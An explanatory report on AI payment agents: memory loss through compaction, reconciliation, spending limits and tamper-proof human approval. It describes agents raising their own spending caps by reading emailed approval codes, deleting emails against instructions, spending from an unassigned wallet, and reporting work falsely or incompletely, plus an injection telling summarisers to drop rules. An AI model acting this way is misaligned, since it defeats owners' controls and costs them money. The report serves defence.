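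Reports value the tokens at between $250,000 and $450,000. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies* explains most of the gap. The tokens were worth about $250,000 when the agent sent them, and their value rose above $440,000 once the story spread. In a post right after the transfer, quoted by ForkLog, the agent also mentioned a quarter of a million dollars.

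SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives the higher figure, $441,000, as the value at the time of the transfer. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives the same figure without a date. The lower figure is more likely to be right for the time of the transfer, because it appears in a post made then.

These figures multiply the number of tokens by the latest price, but nobody could have sold that many tokens at that price. The recipient sold within about fifteen minutes and, because there were too few buyers, received roughly $40,000, or less than 0.08 cents a token. SolanaFloor reports that he sold the full amount, while Cryptoast says he sold only part. For someone deciding how much an agent can lose, $40,000 is a closer estimate of what the wallet could have raised in a quick sale.

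### Lost memory or a misplaced decimal point

A competing theory is that the agent sent too many tokens because of a numerical error. According to Chloe, 4 SOL would have bought about 52,439 tokens, but the agent sent 52,439,283, a thousand times as many. A user on X suggested that the agent had misread the token's decimal places or that the software had passed it a number in the wrong format.

The price does not rule out a misplaced decimal point. At the two valuations, 52,439 tokens would have cost $250 or $450, and the actual purchase of about $300 falls between them. But the agent sent its whole balance, and an error that multiplied the intended amount by a thousand would match that balance only by an extraordinary coincidence. The digits may agree because someone calculated the "intended" amount by dividing the real one by a thousand.

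The theory fits better if the agent misread its balance of 52,439,283 as 52,439.283, which would have looked about right for a $300 purchase. But the agent could still only mistake its balance for the purchase if it had lost track of the tokens it already owned. So a misread number may have contributed to the error, but it does not replace Pash's explanation.

His account does not reproduce the tool calls, and he infers what the agent assumed from what it did. SolanaFloor reports that traders also wondered whether the incident was a publicity stunt. The attention brought in trading fees that helped lift the wallet above $300,000 by the end of the weekend, but a later profit is weak evidence that the incident was planned. Lost memory remains the most plausible cause.

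### What compaction leaves out

Lobstar Wilde's session failed with an error message. Compaction usually gives no sign that anything has gone missing.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and not to act until she told it to. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, and the agent began deleting emails. In the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says compaction lost her original instruction and she had to run to her computer because the agent ignored her messages telling it to stop.

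The explanation of the cause rests on her word, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes it to her. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand but might have missed one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model. Before compaction, the agent never deleted emails without approval in 100 sessions. After compaction, it did in 30. The summary had dropped the approval rule in 75 sessions, and the agent broke the rule in 28 of those (37 per cent), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8 per cent) where the summary kept it. Repeating the rule right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with violations from 30 to 13, but not to zero.

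For a payment agent, the closest test is in Chen (2026), *Governance Decay*. Chen gave seven models one of nine rules, including a ban on purchases above $100, and later asked them to do what the rule forbade. No real purchases took place. With the rule in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke the purchase rule in nine of 21 runs (43 per cent). Across all nine rules, the rate was 30 per cent. Rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, held up much better than a company's own arbitrary rules, such as a spending limit.

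Chen deliberately made the summaries very short. When he varied their length, violations fell from 28 per cent with 15-word summaries to 7 per cent with 300-word ones, so an agent with longer summaries should do better than the main result suggests.

Estimates of how often summaries drop rules vary widely. The summarisers that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17 per cent of the instructions on average, while Salle and colleagues found that summaries of 44 real programming sessions kept about 81 per cent of users' constraints. Wang and colleagues had inserted their instructions into long stretches of other conversation, some of it stitched together from unrelated chats, where little marked them as worth keeping. Many of the constraints in the real sessions described what the user wanted built, and the summaries lost only 6 per cent of those. They lost about 37 per cent of the instructions on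 what not to do or touch, a category that "Never pay a new supplier without asking me" would also fall into.

Repeated compaction makes the problem worse because each summary draws on the previous one. In one benchmark that Salle and colleagues ran, the task came with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth, even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints. The loss varied greatly by model, with an average of 0.51 rules dropped in summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.73 in those by GPT-5.3-Codex.

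Task scores hardly changed for the models with the largest context windows, no matter how often compaction happened. The agents could continue the work by rereading their own files, but those files didn't contain the rules. An agent that has lost its instructions about which invoices not to pay can therefore get a perfect score on a test that only checks whether the invoices get paid.

The best remedy in these experiments was to store rules apart from the conversation and copy them back word for word after each compaction. This eliminated violations in Chen's main test. Rules in the developer's instructions, which many frameworks don't compact, also survived. But when a fake operator message later cancelled the stored rules, the violation rate rose to 17 per cent, and labelling the rules as impossible to override only lowered it to 10 per cent. A spending limit therefore needs to be in the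 code that checks payments as well as in the context.

### Deletion on purpose

Johann Rehberger, who planted false memories in ChatGPT, also reported that a simple prompt injection could delete everything the chatbot had stored about a user. He described the attack in *ChatGPT*, a 2024 post on his blog, Embrace The Red, and recommended that the software ask the user to confirm such a deletion.

Compaction gives an attacker a less direct method. Chen placed a note in material the agent read, telling the summariser to leave out the compliance rules. With one fixed wording, the agents broke the rules in 28 per cent of runs, slightly less than after ordinary compaction, so the note did not raise the average rate. It did affect some models, including GLM-5.1, whose rate rose from zero to 22 per cent. Chen then tried several wordings on three models and kept the most effective one for each, which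 raised the rates to between 65 and 100 per cent. Part of that came from the length of the hostile document, because the same document without a note produced rates of 40 to 85 per cent.

This attack could remove an approval rule from the invoice agent's memory shortly before a suspicious invoice arrives. A dishonest supplier could instead try to remove the agent's record of an earlier payment and send the same bill again. Code that looks up payments in the bank's records gives the same protection whether the agent's own record was lost by accident or removed by an attacker.

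### Recording each payment before sending it

Losing memory is most dangerous after an agent sends a payment and before it learns the result. If the connection fails during that time, an agent that restarts without a record can only guess whether the money moved.

Ordinary code should therefore write an intent record to a database before it sends a payment. The record holds the payee, the amount, the reason and a unique identifier, with the status "intended". The code changes the status to "sent" when it submits the payment and to "settled" or "failed" when the ledger shows the outcome. If the code crashes partway through, the worst result is a record whose outcome is unknown, and the code can look that up. If the code paid first, a crash could leave a payment with no record.

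The identifier can also prevent a double payment if the payment company accepts it as an idempotency key. The company stores each key with its result and, if a second request arrives with the same key, returns the first result without paying again.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a block of time. This works for a retry a few seconds later, but an agent that crashes and restarts in a later block would produce a new key and could pay again. Two genuine purchases of the same data within one block would also get the same key, so the second would never go through. For a bill, the supplier's name and invoice number make a better key. For other purchases, the code can generate a random identifier once, save it in the intent record and reuse it for every retry.

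Where a service does not accept keys, the same paper recommends checking whether an action has already happened before retrying it, and warns that this leaves a short period in which duplicates can still occur. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) shows how this can happen. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post, got no answer in time, listed the recent posts and then published again. The first request took effect 90 seconds into the run, so there were two posts. In another run, the same model attached a key to its request, which made it safe to retry without checking. These tests involved posts, but a delayed payment would cause the same problem. Since the model used a key in only one of these runs, the payment code should add one every time.

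Blockchains partly protect against duplicate payments. Each transaction from an Ethereum address carries a sequence number, and the network accepts only one transaction per number. Resending the same signed transaction is therefore harmless, but signing a new one with the next number can result in paying twice. With x402, the code can wait until the first authorization expires and check the ledger before signing another.

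### Restarting without the right to spend

After a crash, a forced new session or a restored backup, the agent should go through the following steps before it can pay anyone:

1. The wallet software refuses to sign anything. The agent can read and answer messages but not spend.
2. Code loads the wallet's address, the standing limits and the list of payees from storage outside the conversation, where the agent cannot edit them.
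3. Code reads the balances and any pending payments from the blockchain or the bank.
4. Code compares them with the intent records.
5. Code settles every unfinished record or passes it to a person.
6. The wallet software accepts payments again once the records agree.

For the comparison, the code starts from the last balance on which the records and the ledger agreed:

expected balance = last agreed balance + money received − money paid − fees

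It has to do this for every currency and token in the wallet. If the expected balance differs from the real one, something happened that the records do not explain.

The agent's report cannot replace these checks. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had persistent memory, email and command-line access. In several cases, the agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not.

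Suppose the invoice agent crashes while it is paying €480 for paper from an account that held €10,000. The intent record gives the status as "sent". Ignoring fees, the code may find any of these:

| What the bank shows | What probably happened | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| €9,520, and a payment with the right identifier | The payment went through | Marks the record as settled |
| €10,000, and the payment pending | The bank is still processing it | Waits |
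| €10,000, and no trace of the payment | The request was lost or is late | Retries with the same key |
| €9,520, and no payment with that identifier | Some other payment took the money | Keeps spending off and alerts a person |

In the last row, the balance matches the expected total for the wrong reason, so checking the balance alone is not enough. If an outage has lasted for days, the code should also check whether the bank still has the key before retrying, since companies may delete old keys.

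Compaction needs only a simpler version of the same routine, because the program keeps running and no payment is interrupted. The software can reload the standing rules after each compaction, and the payment code can read the balance from the ledger before each payment.

In the Lobstar case, the comparison in step 4 would probably have stopped the transfer. The wallet held 52 million tokens that, according to Pash, no file mentioned. Code that found them would have blocked spending until somebody explained them. An intent record would have caught the error later, when the agent tried to pay, if the record gave the purpose as "send the tokens just bought" and code filled in the number. The transfer would then have been about 35,000 tokens, regardless of what the model took its balance to be. A unique identifier would not have helped, because the agent paid only once.

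Subtracting one balance from the other can give the wrong amount on a public blockchain, because anyone can send tokens to the wallet between the two readings. It is safer for the code to take the amount from the record of the purchase.

### A funded wallet that the agent can no longer find

Lobstar Wilde spent money that was not recorded in its memory. An agent can also lose access to money that its owner knows it has. *Why Agent Wallets Keep Losing Money* (Nunes, 2026) describes how this happened at Rhumb, a company that builds software for agents. Rhumb set up a wallet with Awal, a command-line tool from the exchange Coinbase, and funded it with $5 in USDC. The first x402 payments worked.

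Two days later the company logged in again by a different email route, and the tool created a new, empty wallet without warning. The $5 was still at the old address, but Awal had no command to list wallets, switch between them or export a private key. The background program that handled payments also stopped responding. Rhumb spent five hours on the recovery and wrote a program to search the wallet's local files. It regained access by logging in with the original email.

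Nobody lost money, despite the article's title. Nunes says there was no user error, but his timeline suggests the different login caused the switch. The tool was at fault for giving no warning and offering no way to switch back. Rhumb sells related software, and Nunes names several other agent frameworks that could have the same problem but gives no example from any of them. Still, software that ties a wallet to a login could plausibly cause the same switch whenever a session expires or an agent moves to another machine.

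Checking the ledger does not reveal the problem if the code looks up the wrong wallet. The new wallet is empty, so the ledger correctly shows a balance of zero. If the owner has set up automatic top-ups, those top-ups may then send more money to the new address while customers keep paying the old one.

This is why step 2 loads the wallet's address from storage outside the agent. After every login, the code should compare the address it receives with the stored one, and stop if they differ. The owner also needs a way to recover the wallet without the agent's session, such as a backup of the private key that the agent cannot read. It is worth testing this by logging out and back in while the wallet holds only a few dollars.

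## Setting spending limits and approvals the agent cannot change

Even an agent with a perfect memory will eventually pay the wrong seller if it buys from strangers. A policy layer, which is ordinary software or a program on a blockchain, limits the loss by checking each payment against fixed rules and refusing any that break them. This works only if every payment passes through the check and the agent cannot change the rules. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could change the rules on a commercial wallet. Nine of the ten models raised their own spending cap at least once, although no attacker had asked them to.

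### The controls and who enforces them

The controls below do not rely on the model for enforcement, so an injection that fools the model can cause only payments that the controls permit.

| Control | Who enforces it | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | Wallet provider, bank or smart contract | One large theft | Many small thefts |
| Cap per period | Wallet provider, bank or smart contract | Losses above the cap in that period | Losses up to the cap, again in each new period |
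| Allowlist of recipients | Wallet provider, bank or smart contract | Payments to a stranger | Overcharging by a listed recipient |
| Key that expires | The service or contract that accepts the key | Use of a stolen key after the deadline | Misuse before the deadline |
| Smart-contract account | The blockchain network | Any transaction that breaks the account's rules | Payments within the rules, and bugs in the contract |
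| Several signatures | The network or the wallet software | Theft with one stolen key | Payments that the other signers don't check |
| Delay | Bank or smart contract | Thefts that somebody notices in time | Thefts that nobody notices |
| Human approval | The service that waits for it | Payments that the person recognises as wrong | Careless approvals and faked ones |

### How much a cap lets through

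A cap per payment does little by itself. With a limit of €5, an attacker who controls the agent can take €5,000 in a thousand payments, and software can send those quickly. A cap per period bounds the total. Suppose the wallet holds *B*, the daily cap is *D*, and somebody stops the agent *T* days after the theft begins. If the cap resets at midnight,

loss ≤ min(*B*, *D* × (*T* + 1))

The formula includes an extra day because the attacker can spend one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. With €5,000 in the wallet, a daily cap of €200 and three days before anyone reacts, the attacker can take at most €800. A cap on spending over the latest 24 hours, instead of the calendar day, prevents the attacker from spending two allowances around midnight. A weekly cap adds protection only if it is less than seven times the daily cap.

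Which assets the cap covers also matters. Circle, which issues USDC, offers agent wallets whose owners can set limits per transaction, day, week and month. If the owner sets none, Circle applies a limit of 100 USDC a month. These limits cover only USDC and its euro equivalent, EURC. Such a limit would not have applied to the 52 million LOBSTAR tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away.

A trading agent can lose money by buying at bad prices as well as through theft. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that on 11 November the exchange Coinbase introduced a cap per trade, a limit on trading over 24 hours, and an automatic stop. If the portfolio falls by more than a percentage the owner has chosen, the stop prevents the agent from trading until the owner turns trading back on. This prevents further bad trades, but the tokens the agent has already bought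 can keep losing value.

### Allowlists and token approvals

Circle offers two kinds of allowlist, so an owner has to check what a given one restricts. A contract allowlist limits which blockchain programs the agent can call, and a recipient allowlist limits who can receive money.

Circle recommends a transfer limit together with a contract allowlist. The allowlist doesn't apply to plain USDC transfers, so an agent with the recommended settings can still send USDC to any address, up to the limit. To prevent that, the owner has to add a recipient rule.

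A token approval lets someone else take tokens from the wallet later. Circle counts the full approved amount against the cap when the agent submits the approval. But if the owner puts the USDC contract on the contract allowlist, the agent can approve anyone as a spender unless a recipient rule forbids it. Setting a policy also doesn't cancel approvals the agent gave earlier. Whoever holds one can use it outside Circle, where Circle's checks don't apply, so the owner needs to revoke old approvals.

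### Rules on the blockchain, expiring keys and shared signing

A smart-contract account holds the money in a program on the blockchain, and the network applies the program's rules to every transaction. An attacker who steals the agent's key still can't exceed the cap written into the program. The owner needs a separate key to change the rules, and the rules offer little protection if the agent can access that key. A smart contract also can't easily check facts that the blockchain doesn't record, such as whether the paper billed on an invoice arrived.

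The owner can give the agent a key that works only for certain payments and expires at a set time. Eco, a company that sells payment software, lists several versions of this, including access tokens that expire after 30 minutes and token approvals with an end date. Expiry helps if someone finds an old key, but it does much less against prompt injection, because a malicious page only has to trigger one payment while the key is valid.

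Expiry also fails if the agent can renew its own access. Circle's documentation gives the length of a login session as 7 days in one version and 28 days in another, but in either case an agent that can read the owner's email can log in again by itself. Coinbase's instructions for agents, copied in skills.sh's *Authenticating with the Agentic Wallet*, explicitly allow agents with email access to "authenticate the wallet" themselves. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes a cap on what an agent can spend per session, but that cap holds only if a new login doesn't reset it.

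Shared signing splits the power to pay between several keys or parts of a key. In Circle's *Agent Wallets*, a valid signature requires both of the key's two shares, and the agent never sees either. Circle can't move the money alone, and an attacker can't steal the key from the model's context. As with any hidden key, though, the agent can still request payments. A second signer prevents a bad payment only by checking something independently, as a bookkeeper does by comparing the invoice with the order. A second agent running the same model on the same email probably isn't an independent check, since the text that fooled the first agent may well fool the second.

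Delays are useful for rule changes as well as for payments that can wait. If a higher cap or a new recipient takes effect only after a day, and the wallet provider notifies the owner somewhere the agent can't delete the message, the owner has time to cancel. Lower caps can take effect immediately.

These controls apply to particular wallets and accounts, so a limit on the wallet an owner assigns to an agent does not cover other wallets the agent can reach. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes OpenAI's October report of an internal research model that spent test-network tokens from a wallet nobody had given it.

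### The test of Circle's agent wallets

Breckenridge and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Yale gave an agent a Circle wallet, a web browser and access to the user's email, a common combination in personal assistants. The wallet held 10 USDC, and the owner's policy allowed one cent per transaction and one cent per day. Circle requires a one-time code for any change to the policy and emails it to the account owner. The agent could request a change and read the inbox where the code arrived.

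The researchers ran each of three scenarios 20 times with each of ten models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT, Gemini and Claude families. In the first two scenarios, the agent had to pay three one-cent invoices, but paying all three in one day would exceed the cap.

| Task | What the attacker emailed | Models that raised their own cap at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Pay three invoices | Nothing | 9 of 10 |
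| Pay three invoices | Encouragement to raise the cap | 7 of 10 |
| Summarise the inbox | Payment requests that impersonated the user | 5 of 10, and all five also paid the attacker |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 left the cap alone in all 20 runs of the first scenario, though that many runs can still miss a rare failure. It paid what the cap allowed and told the user about the remaining invoices. The other nine models each raised their caps at least once, but not necessarily in most runs. The rates differed widely between models, and more capable models did not consistently do better.

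The instructions told the agent to stop and ask if a request conflicted with the user's constraints, which surely include a spending cap. But the invoice task also told the agent that it was running without human supervision, which may have made stopping look pointless. Different wording might well lower the rates. The result still matters to owners, because many people want an agent so that they can leave it unattended.

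Agents also varied in how much they changed the cap and how they reported it. In one run without an attacker, Claude Sonnet 5 needed three cents and raised the daily cap from one cent to $5, then told the user what it had done. In a run with the encouraging email, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the cap to $1 and reported only that it had paid all the invoices. An owner who relied on the agent to report policy changes would have missed the second one.

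Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised the cap less often with the second scenario's malicious email than without it, because they sometimes recognised the email as an injection and turned to the user. Such a model could therefore score well on a test of resistance to injection even though it raises its cap more often when it is just trying to finish an ordinary job.

In the third scenario, the Qwen and DeepSeek models frequently paid the impersonator. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in one run, while the newer Gemini model and the GPT and Claude models largely resisted. Most models stopped to ask for permission, but the attacker had anticipated the question and sent further emails posing as the user's answer. The researchers had refined a single set of emails to work on as many models as possible, so an attacker who knew which model a victim used might do better.

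The title of PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) refers to trickery, but in this third scenario nobody tricked the nine models that raised their caps to pay genuine invoices. All three scenarios used a real wallet and real money, but the victims were the researchers, and the study documents no theft from a Circle customer.

### Why the emailed code did not protect the cap

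Circle intended the code to involve a person. According to Circle's *Skill*, a set of instructions it publishes for agents, the agent runs the command that changes the limit and then waits for the human to enter the code. But the code proves only that whoever entered it could read the inbox. In the test, the agent could read the inbox, so it could both request a change and approve it.

Moving the code elsewhere on the same machine would not help. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no approval procedure is secure if every message between the person and the service passes through a machine that the agent fully controls. The agent can run an imitation of the person on that machine, pass it the service's request, and send its approval back to the service. The service receives the same messages that a genuine approval would produce, so it can't tell the two apart. The proof assumes that the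 person and the service share no secret beforehand, but a password would add only limited protection, because the agent could copy it the first time the person typed it.

Breckenridge and colleagues reported their results to Circle on 22 September 2026, and they say that Circle responded by adding a warning to its documentation. The warning, in Circle's *Quickstart*, reads: "Never give an AI agent unrestricted access to your email account." Circle explains that anyone who can read the inbox can log in to the wallet, and asks owners to enter the login codes themselves.

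Circle told the news site CoinDesk that its documentation expressly tells users to keep agents away from the inbox, according to *Agjentët e inteligjencës artificiale i rritën vetë limitet e shpenzimeve kripto*, an Albanian article based on CoinDesk's. Following this advice blocks the route that the agents used in the test. The researchers call the warning sensible but object that it shifts the burden to users, many of whom want an assistant that handles both email and payments. The agent might also still reach the inbox through a stored password or a browser that is logged in. Coin-Turk, a Turkish site, found no product change in Circle's statements apart from the warning.

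An easy improvement would be to give the wallet a separate email address, which the owner opens only on a phone the agent can't use. This still relies on the owner to keep the agent out of that email account.

Other wallets may have the same fault. Breckenridge and colleagues point to similar designs at Coinbase and MetaMask but tested neither. Coinbase's newer trading controls look stronger as described. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* says that the controls run on Coinbase's servers and that the owner changes them from an account protected by a password and a second factor. Coinbase concludes that an agent can't change its own permissions. That is true as long as the agent can't use the owner's browser session or read the second factor. The Circle test is a good reason to check whether it can do either.

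### Tying a person's approval to one transaction

Breckenridge and colleagues also worked out what a secure approval requires. The person needs a device that the agent doesn't control, such as a phone, and the device needs suitable connections to the person and to the service. With *H* for the human, *D* for the device and *S* for the service, a secure procedure exists exactly when

(*D*→*H* is private or *H*→*D* is unforgeable) and (*S*→*D* is private or *D*→*S* is unforgeable)

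A connection is private if the agent can't read the messages sent over it, and unforgeable if the agent can't insert or alter them. A fingerprint sensor can help make the connection from the person to the device unforgeable, because software on a laptop can't physically touch the sensor. To protect the connection to the service from forgery, the device can sign its messages with a secret key. The service then needs evidence that the key is inside a genuine device and not on the agent's computer. The manufacturer can provide this evidence in a signed certificate, a process called attestation.

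Many familiar security methods fail one of these conditions:

| Approval method | Does it guarantee a person's approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code by email or text message | No | An agent that can read the messages can use the code |
| App that generates six-digit codes | No | The code isn't tied to a transaction, and an agent can copy the app's secret during set-up |
| Security key without a screen | No | The person can't see what the key is signing |
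| Push notification in an app such as Duo Mobile | No | The service gets no proof that the approval key is in a genuine phone |
| Ledger hardware wallet, key made from a recovery phrase | Only if the owner keeps the phrase from the agent | Anyone with the phrase can recreate the key elsewhere |
| Ledger hardware wallet, key that can't leave the device | Yes, with an app built for the purpose | The device shows the transaction and signs it after the owner confirms |
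| Countersign | Yes, if the phone's operating system is sound | The phone shows the transaction and signs it after a fingerprint or face scan |

The security key's failure is the least obvious, because these keys protect logins well. The owner has to touch the key, but it then signs whatever the laptop sends it. An agent in control of the laptop could show the owner a request to pay €10 while sending the key a request to pay €1,000.

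Countersign is the researchers' own prototype, an open-source app for Android phones and iPhones. It works as follows:

1. During set-up, the phone creates a signing key in its secure hardware and sends the service the matching public key, with evidence from Google's or Apple's attestation system.
2. When the agent requests an action that needs approval, the service sends the exact text of the action to the app.
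3. The app displays the text, and the owner confirms with a fingerprint or face scan.
4. The phone signs the displayed text, and the service checks the signature before it carries out the action.

The agent may carry the messages between the service and the phone, but it can't produce the signature. A signature on "pay €480 to the paper supplier" is valid only for that text. The service should add a unique number to each request, so that nobody can reuse the approval to pay the same bill twice.

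The guarantee depends on the phone, because a malicious program that controls the operating system could show the owner one transaction and have the phone sign another. On Android, the service can ask Google with each approval whether the phone still appears intact, but the check misses attacks made on the core of the operating system since the last restart. Apple offers no equivalent check, so on an iPhone the service has to assume that nobody has removed the system's protections. Countersign also has no procedure yet for an owner who loses the phone.

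The argument for Countersign is based on the proof and an analysis of how phones handle keys. Breckenridge and colleagues report no experiment in which agents tried to get past it. Owners can't use it until a wallet provider builds it into its service, but that should take only modest work, since the core is about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each phone app. Until then, an owner can get part of the benefit by approving changes on a separate device that the agent has never had access to.

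### What an AP2 mandate proves

The mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol also tie a signature to specific terms, such as one named pair of sneakers for less than €250. The signature shows that someone with the user's key agreed to those terms and that nobody has altered them since. A merchant or payment company that compares the purchase with the mandate can refuse to let the agent buy a €300 pair.

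A mandate doesn't prove that the user read the terms, and it proves that a person signed them only if the agent can't reach the signing key. An agent with access to the key could write its own mandate, much as the agents in the Circle test approved their own caps. Even a genuine mandate doesn't guarantee a good purchase. If a malicious page leads the agent to a seller of counterfeit sneakers at €249, the price still meets the signed condition.

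An instruction is even harder to prove if it never becomes part of a signed record. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an article by the researcher Aashis Luitel, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer records an order from the user's account, the agent's provider records the instruction, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The agent may even have used a valid authorization that the user gave weeks earlier for something else.

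Luitel proposes turning each request into limits that other companies' software can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and having the user approve them before the agent starts. The retailer and the payment service would then check the limits before accepting an order. But if a language model translates the request into limits, the user has to notice its mistakes. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require many agents to keep records of what they do for users, but Luitel notes that it doesn't expressly require records that link across companies.

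Proof and Circle have announced a similar demonstration in which a merchant receives a verified identity credential and a signed approval for one specific purchase. The merchant keeps signed evidence of who approved the purchase, in case of a dispute. A company announcement of a demonstration provides little evidence of how well the arrangement would work against an attacker.

### Approving only what needs a person

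A secure channel for approvals doesn't make the person pay attention. Breckenridge and colleagues don't study whether people read requests or approve them out of habit. Meta's warning that users may confirm without reading applies to Countersign as much as to an ordinary pop-up. The theoretical paper *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* distinguishes trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end, and a continuing exchange between person and system. It finds that their safety differs greatly. Tapping "approve" is at best a single action at the end, after the agent has chosen the seller and the price.

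The number of approval requests probably has a large effect on whether a person catches fraud. As an invented example, suppose a person who reads a request carefully recognises a fraudulent one 90 per cent of the time. If the agent sends 40 requests a day and the person reads a tenth of them, the chance of catching a particular fraud is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent. If the agent sends two requests a day and the person reads both, the chance is 90 per cent, provided the fraudulent payment is one of the two.

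Individual approval is also too expensive for very small purchases. At €20 an hour, ten seconds of a person's time costs about 5.6 cents, more than the five-cent data query bought through x402. A monthly budget makes more sense for these purchases, with a person approving only increases to it.

Stripe, a payment company, began by requiring the owner to approve every request an agent makes through its Link wallet. After approval, the agent receives a card or token that works only once. This prevents a thief from reusing it for another purchase, but it doesn't stop a bad purchase that the owner has approved. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* says the company plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent can act without approval. Owners would then review fewer requests, so spending limits and allowlists would have to catch more of the bad payments.

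For the company with the invoice agent, a workable division might look like this:

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| Invoice from a known supplier that matches an order and fits within the caps | Code pays it |
| Invoice that exceeds the order by more than the tolerance, or has no order | A person sees the invoice and the order side by side, and decides |
| New supplier or changed account number | A person phones the supplier and approves on a separate device; the change takes effect after a day |
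| Higher cap | The owner approves on a separate device; the change takes effect after a day |
| Lower cap or complete stop | Any employee can do it, with immediate effect |

As with any confirmation message, the approval screen should take the recipient and amount from the transaction, not from the agent's description of it.

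## Finding out why the same agent acts differently on the same input

In the test of Circle's wallets, Gemini 2.5 Flash paid the impersonator in one of its 20 runs, although the researchers gave it the same task every time. An owner who finds a payment like that needs to know the cause before choosing a remedy, because changing the model's settings won't help if a data service returned a wrong price.

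### Four sources of variation

The same request can lead to different actions for four reasons, and an investigator can separate them by changing one thing at a time.

| Source | Example | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The software draws a less probable word | Set the temperature to zero, or fix the random seed, and repeat |
| Numerical differences | The same request gets slightly different probabilities on a busy server | Run a copy of the model on your own hardware, first alone and then alongside other requests |
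| Changes by the provider | The provider updates the model or its settings | Send the same test prompts every week and compare the answers |
| Changing tool results | A price moves, or a reply arrives too late | Replace the tools with recorded responses and repeat |

The tools are a sensible place to start, because two runs a minute apart may receive different token prices, which means their inputs differ. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay with frozen responses. A replay needs more than a list of recorded responses, since the agent may make a call it did not make the first time. The test software needs a rule for such calls, for example to stop the run and report it. It also has to reset any simulated balance between runs.

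If the agent still varies with frozen tools, sampling is the next suspect. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 99.3 per cent at 0.2. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. A seed is the starting number of the random number generator. Fixing it makes the draws repeat even at temperatures above zero, as long as the probabilities stay the same.

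An investigator should check which temperature the provider actually received. Agno, a framework for building agents, had a bug that ignored a temperature of zero for Claude models, which then ran at a default near 1.0. Agno announced the fix in *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026). Khatchadourian found that his own logs gave a temperature of zero for Claude when the requests had left the setting out. Some newer models don't offer the setting. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it.

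Changes by the provider are harder to detect because the customer can't inspect the servers. The customer can, however, send each test prompt 20 times within an hour and repeat this every week. Variation within the hour probably comes from sampling or numerical differences, while a lasting shift from one week to the next suggests that the provider changed something. The change can also be a fault. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites Anthropic's September 2025 report that a wrongly compiled sampling program caused random anomalies in Claude's output, but only at certain batch sizes.

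### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

At temperature zero the software makes no random draws, but the scores can still change between runs. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

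Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 10.0 and seven copies of 0.04. The exact sum is 10.28. If it adds them one after another, it gets 10.04 after the first step and rounds this to 10.0. The same happens at every later step, so the result is 10.0. If it splits the eight numbers into two halves and adds each half separately, the first half still gives 10.0, but the second half contains only small numbers and gives 0.16. Together they make 10.16, which it rounds to 10.2.

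If this sum is the score of one word and another word scores 10.1, the other word scores higher in the first case and lower in the second. Real hardware keeps more digits when it adds, so the differences are much smaller and matter only when two words are almost tied. Such near-ties can occur at many points in a long answer.

Kernels, the programs that do a model's arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), normally combine results from the GPU's many parallel cores in a fixed order. For this reason, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, rejects the popular explanation that the order changes mainly because the cores finish at different times. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times gave exactly the same numbers each time.

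The order of addition changes with the size of the batch. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When it has many requests, each core can add up one whole sum. When it has few, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the kernel splits a long sum among several cores and combines the parts, as in the second calculation above. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server would produce the same answers if it received the same set of requests again, but each customer controls only their own request.

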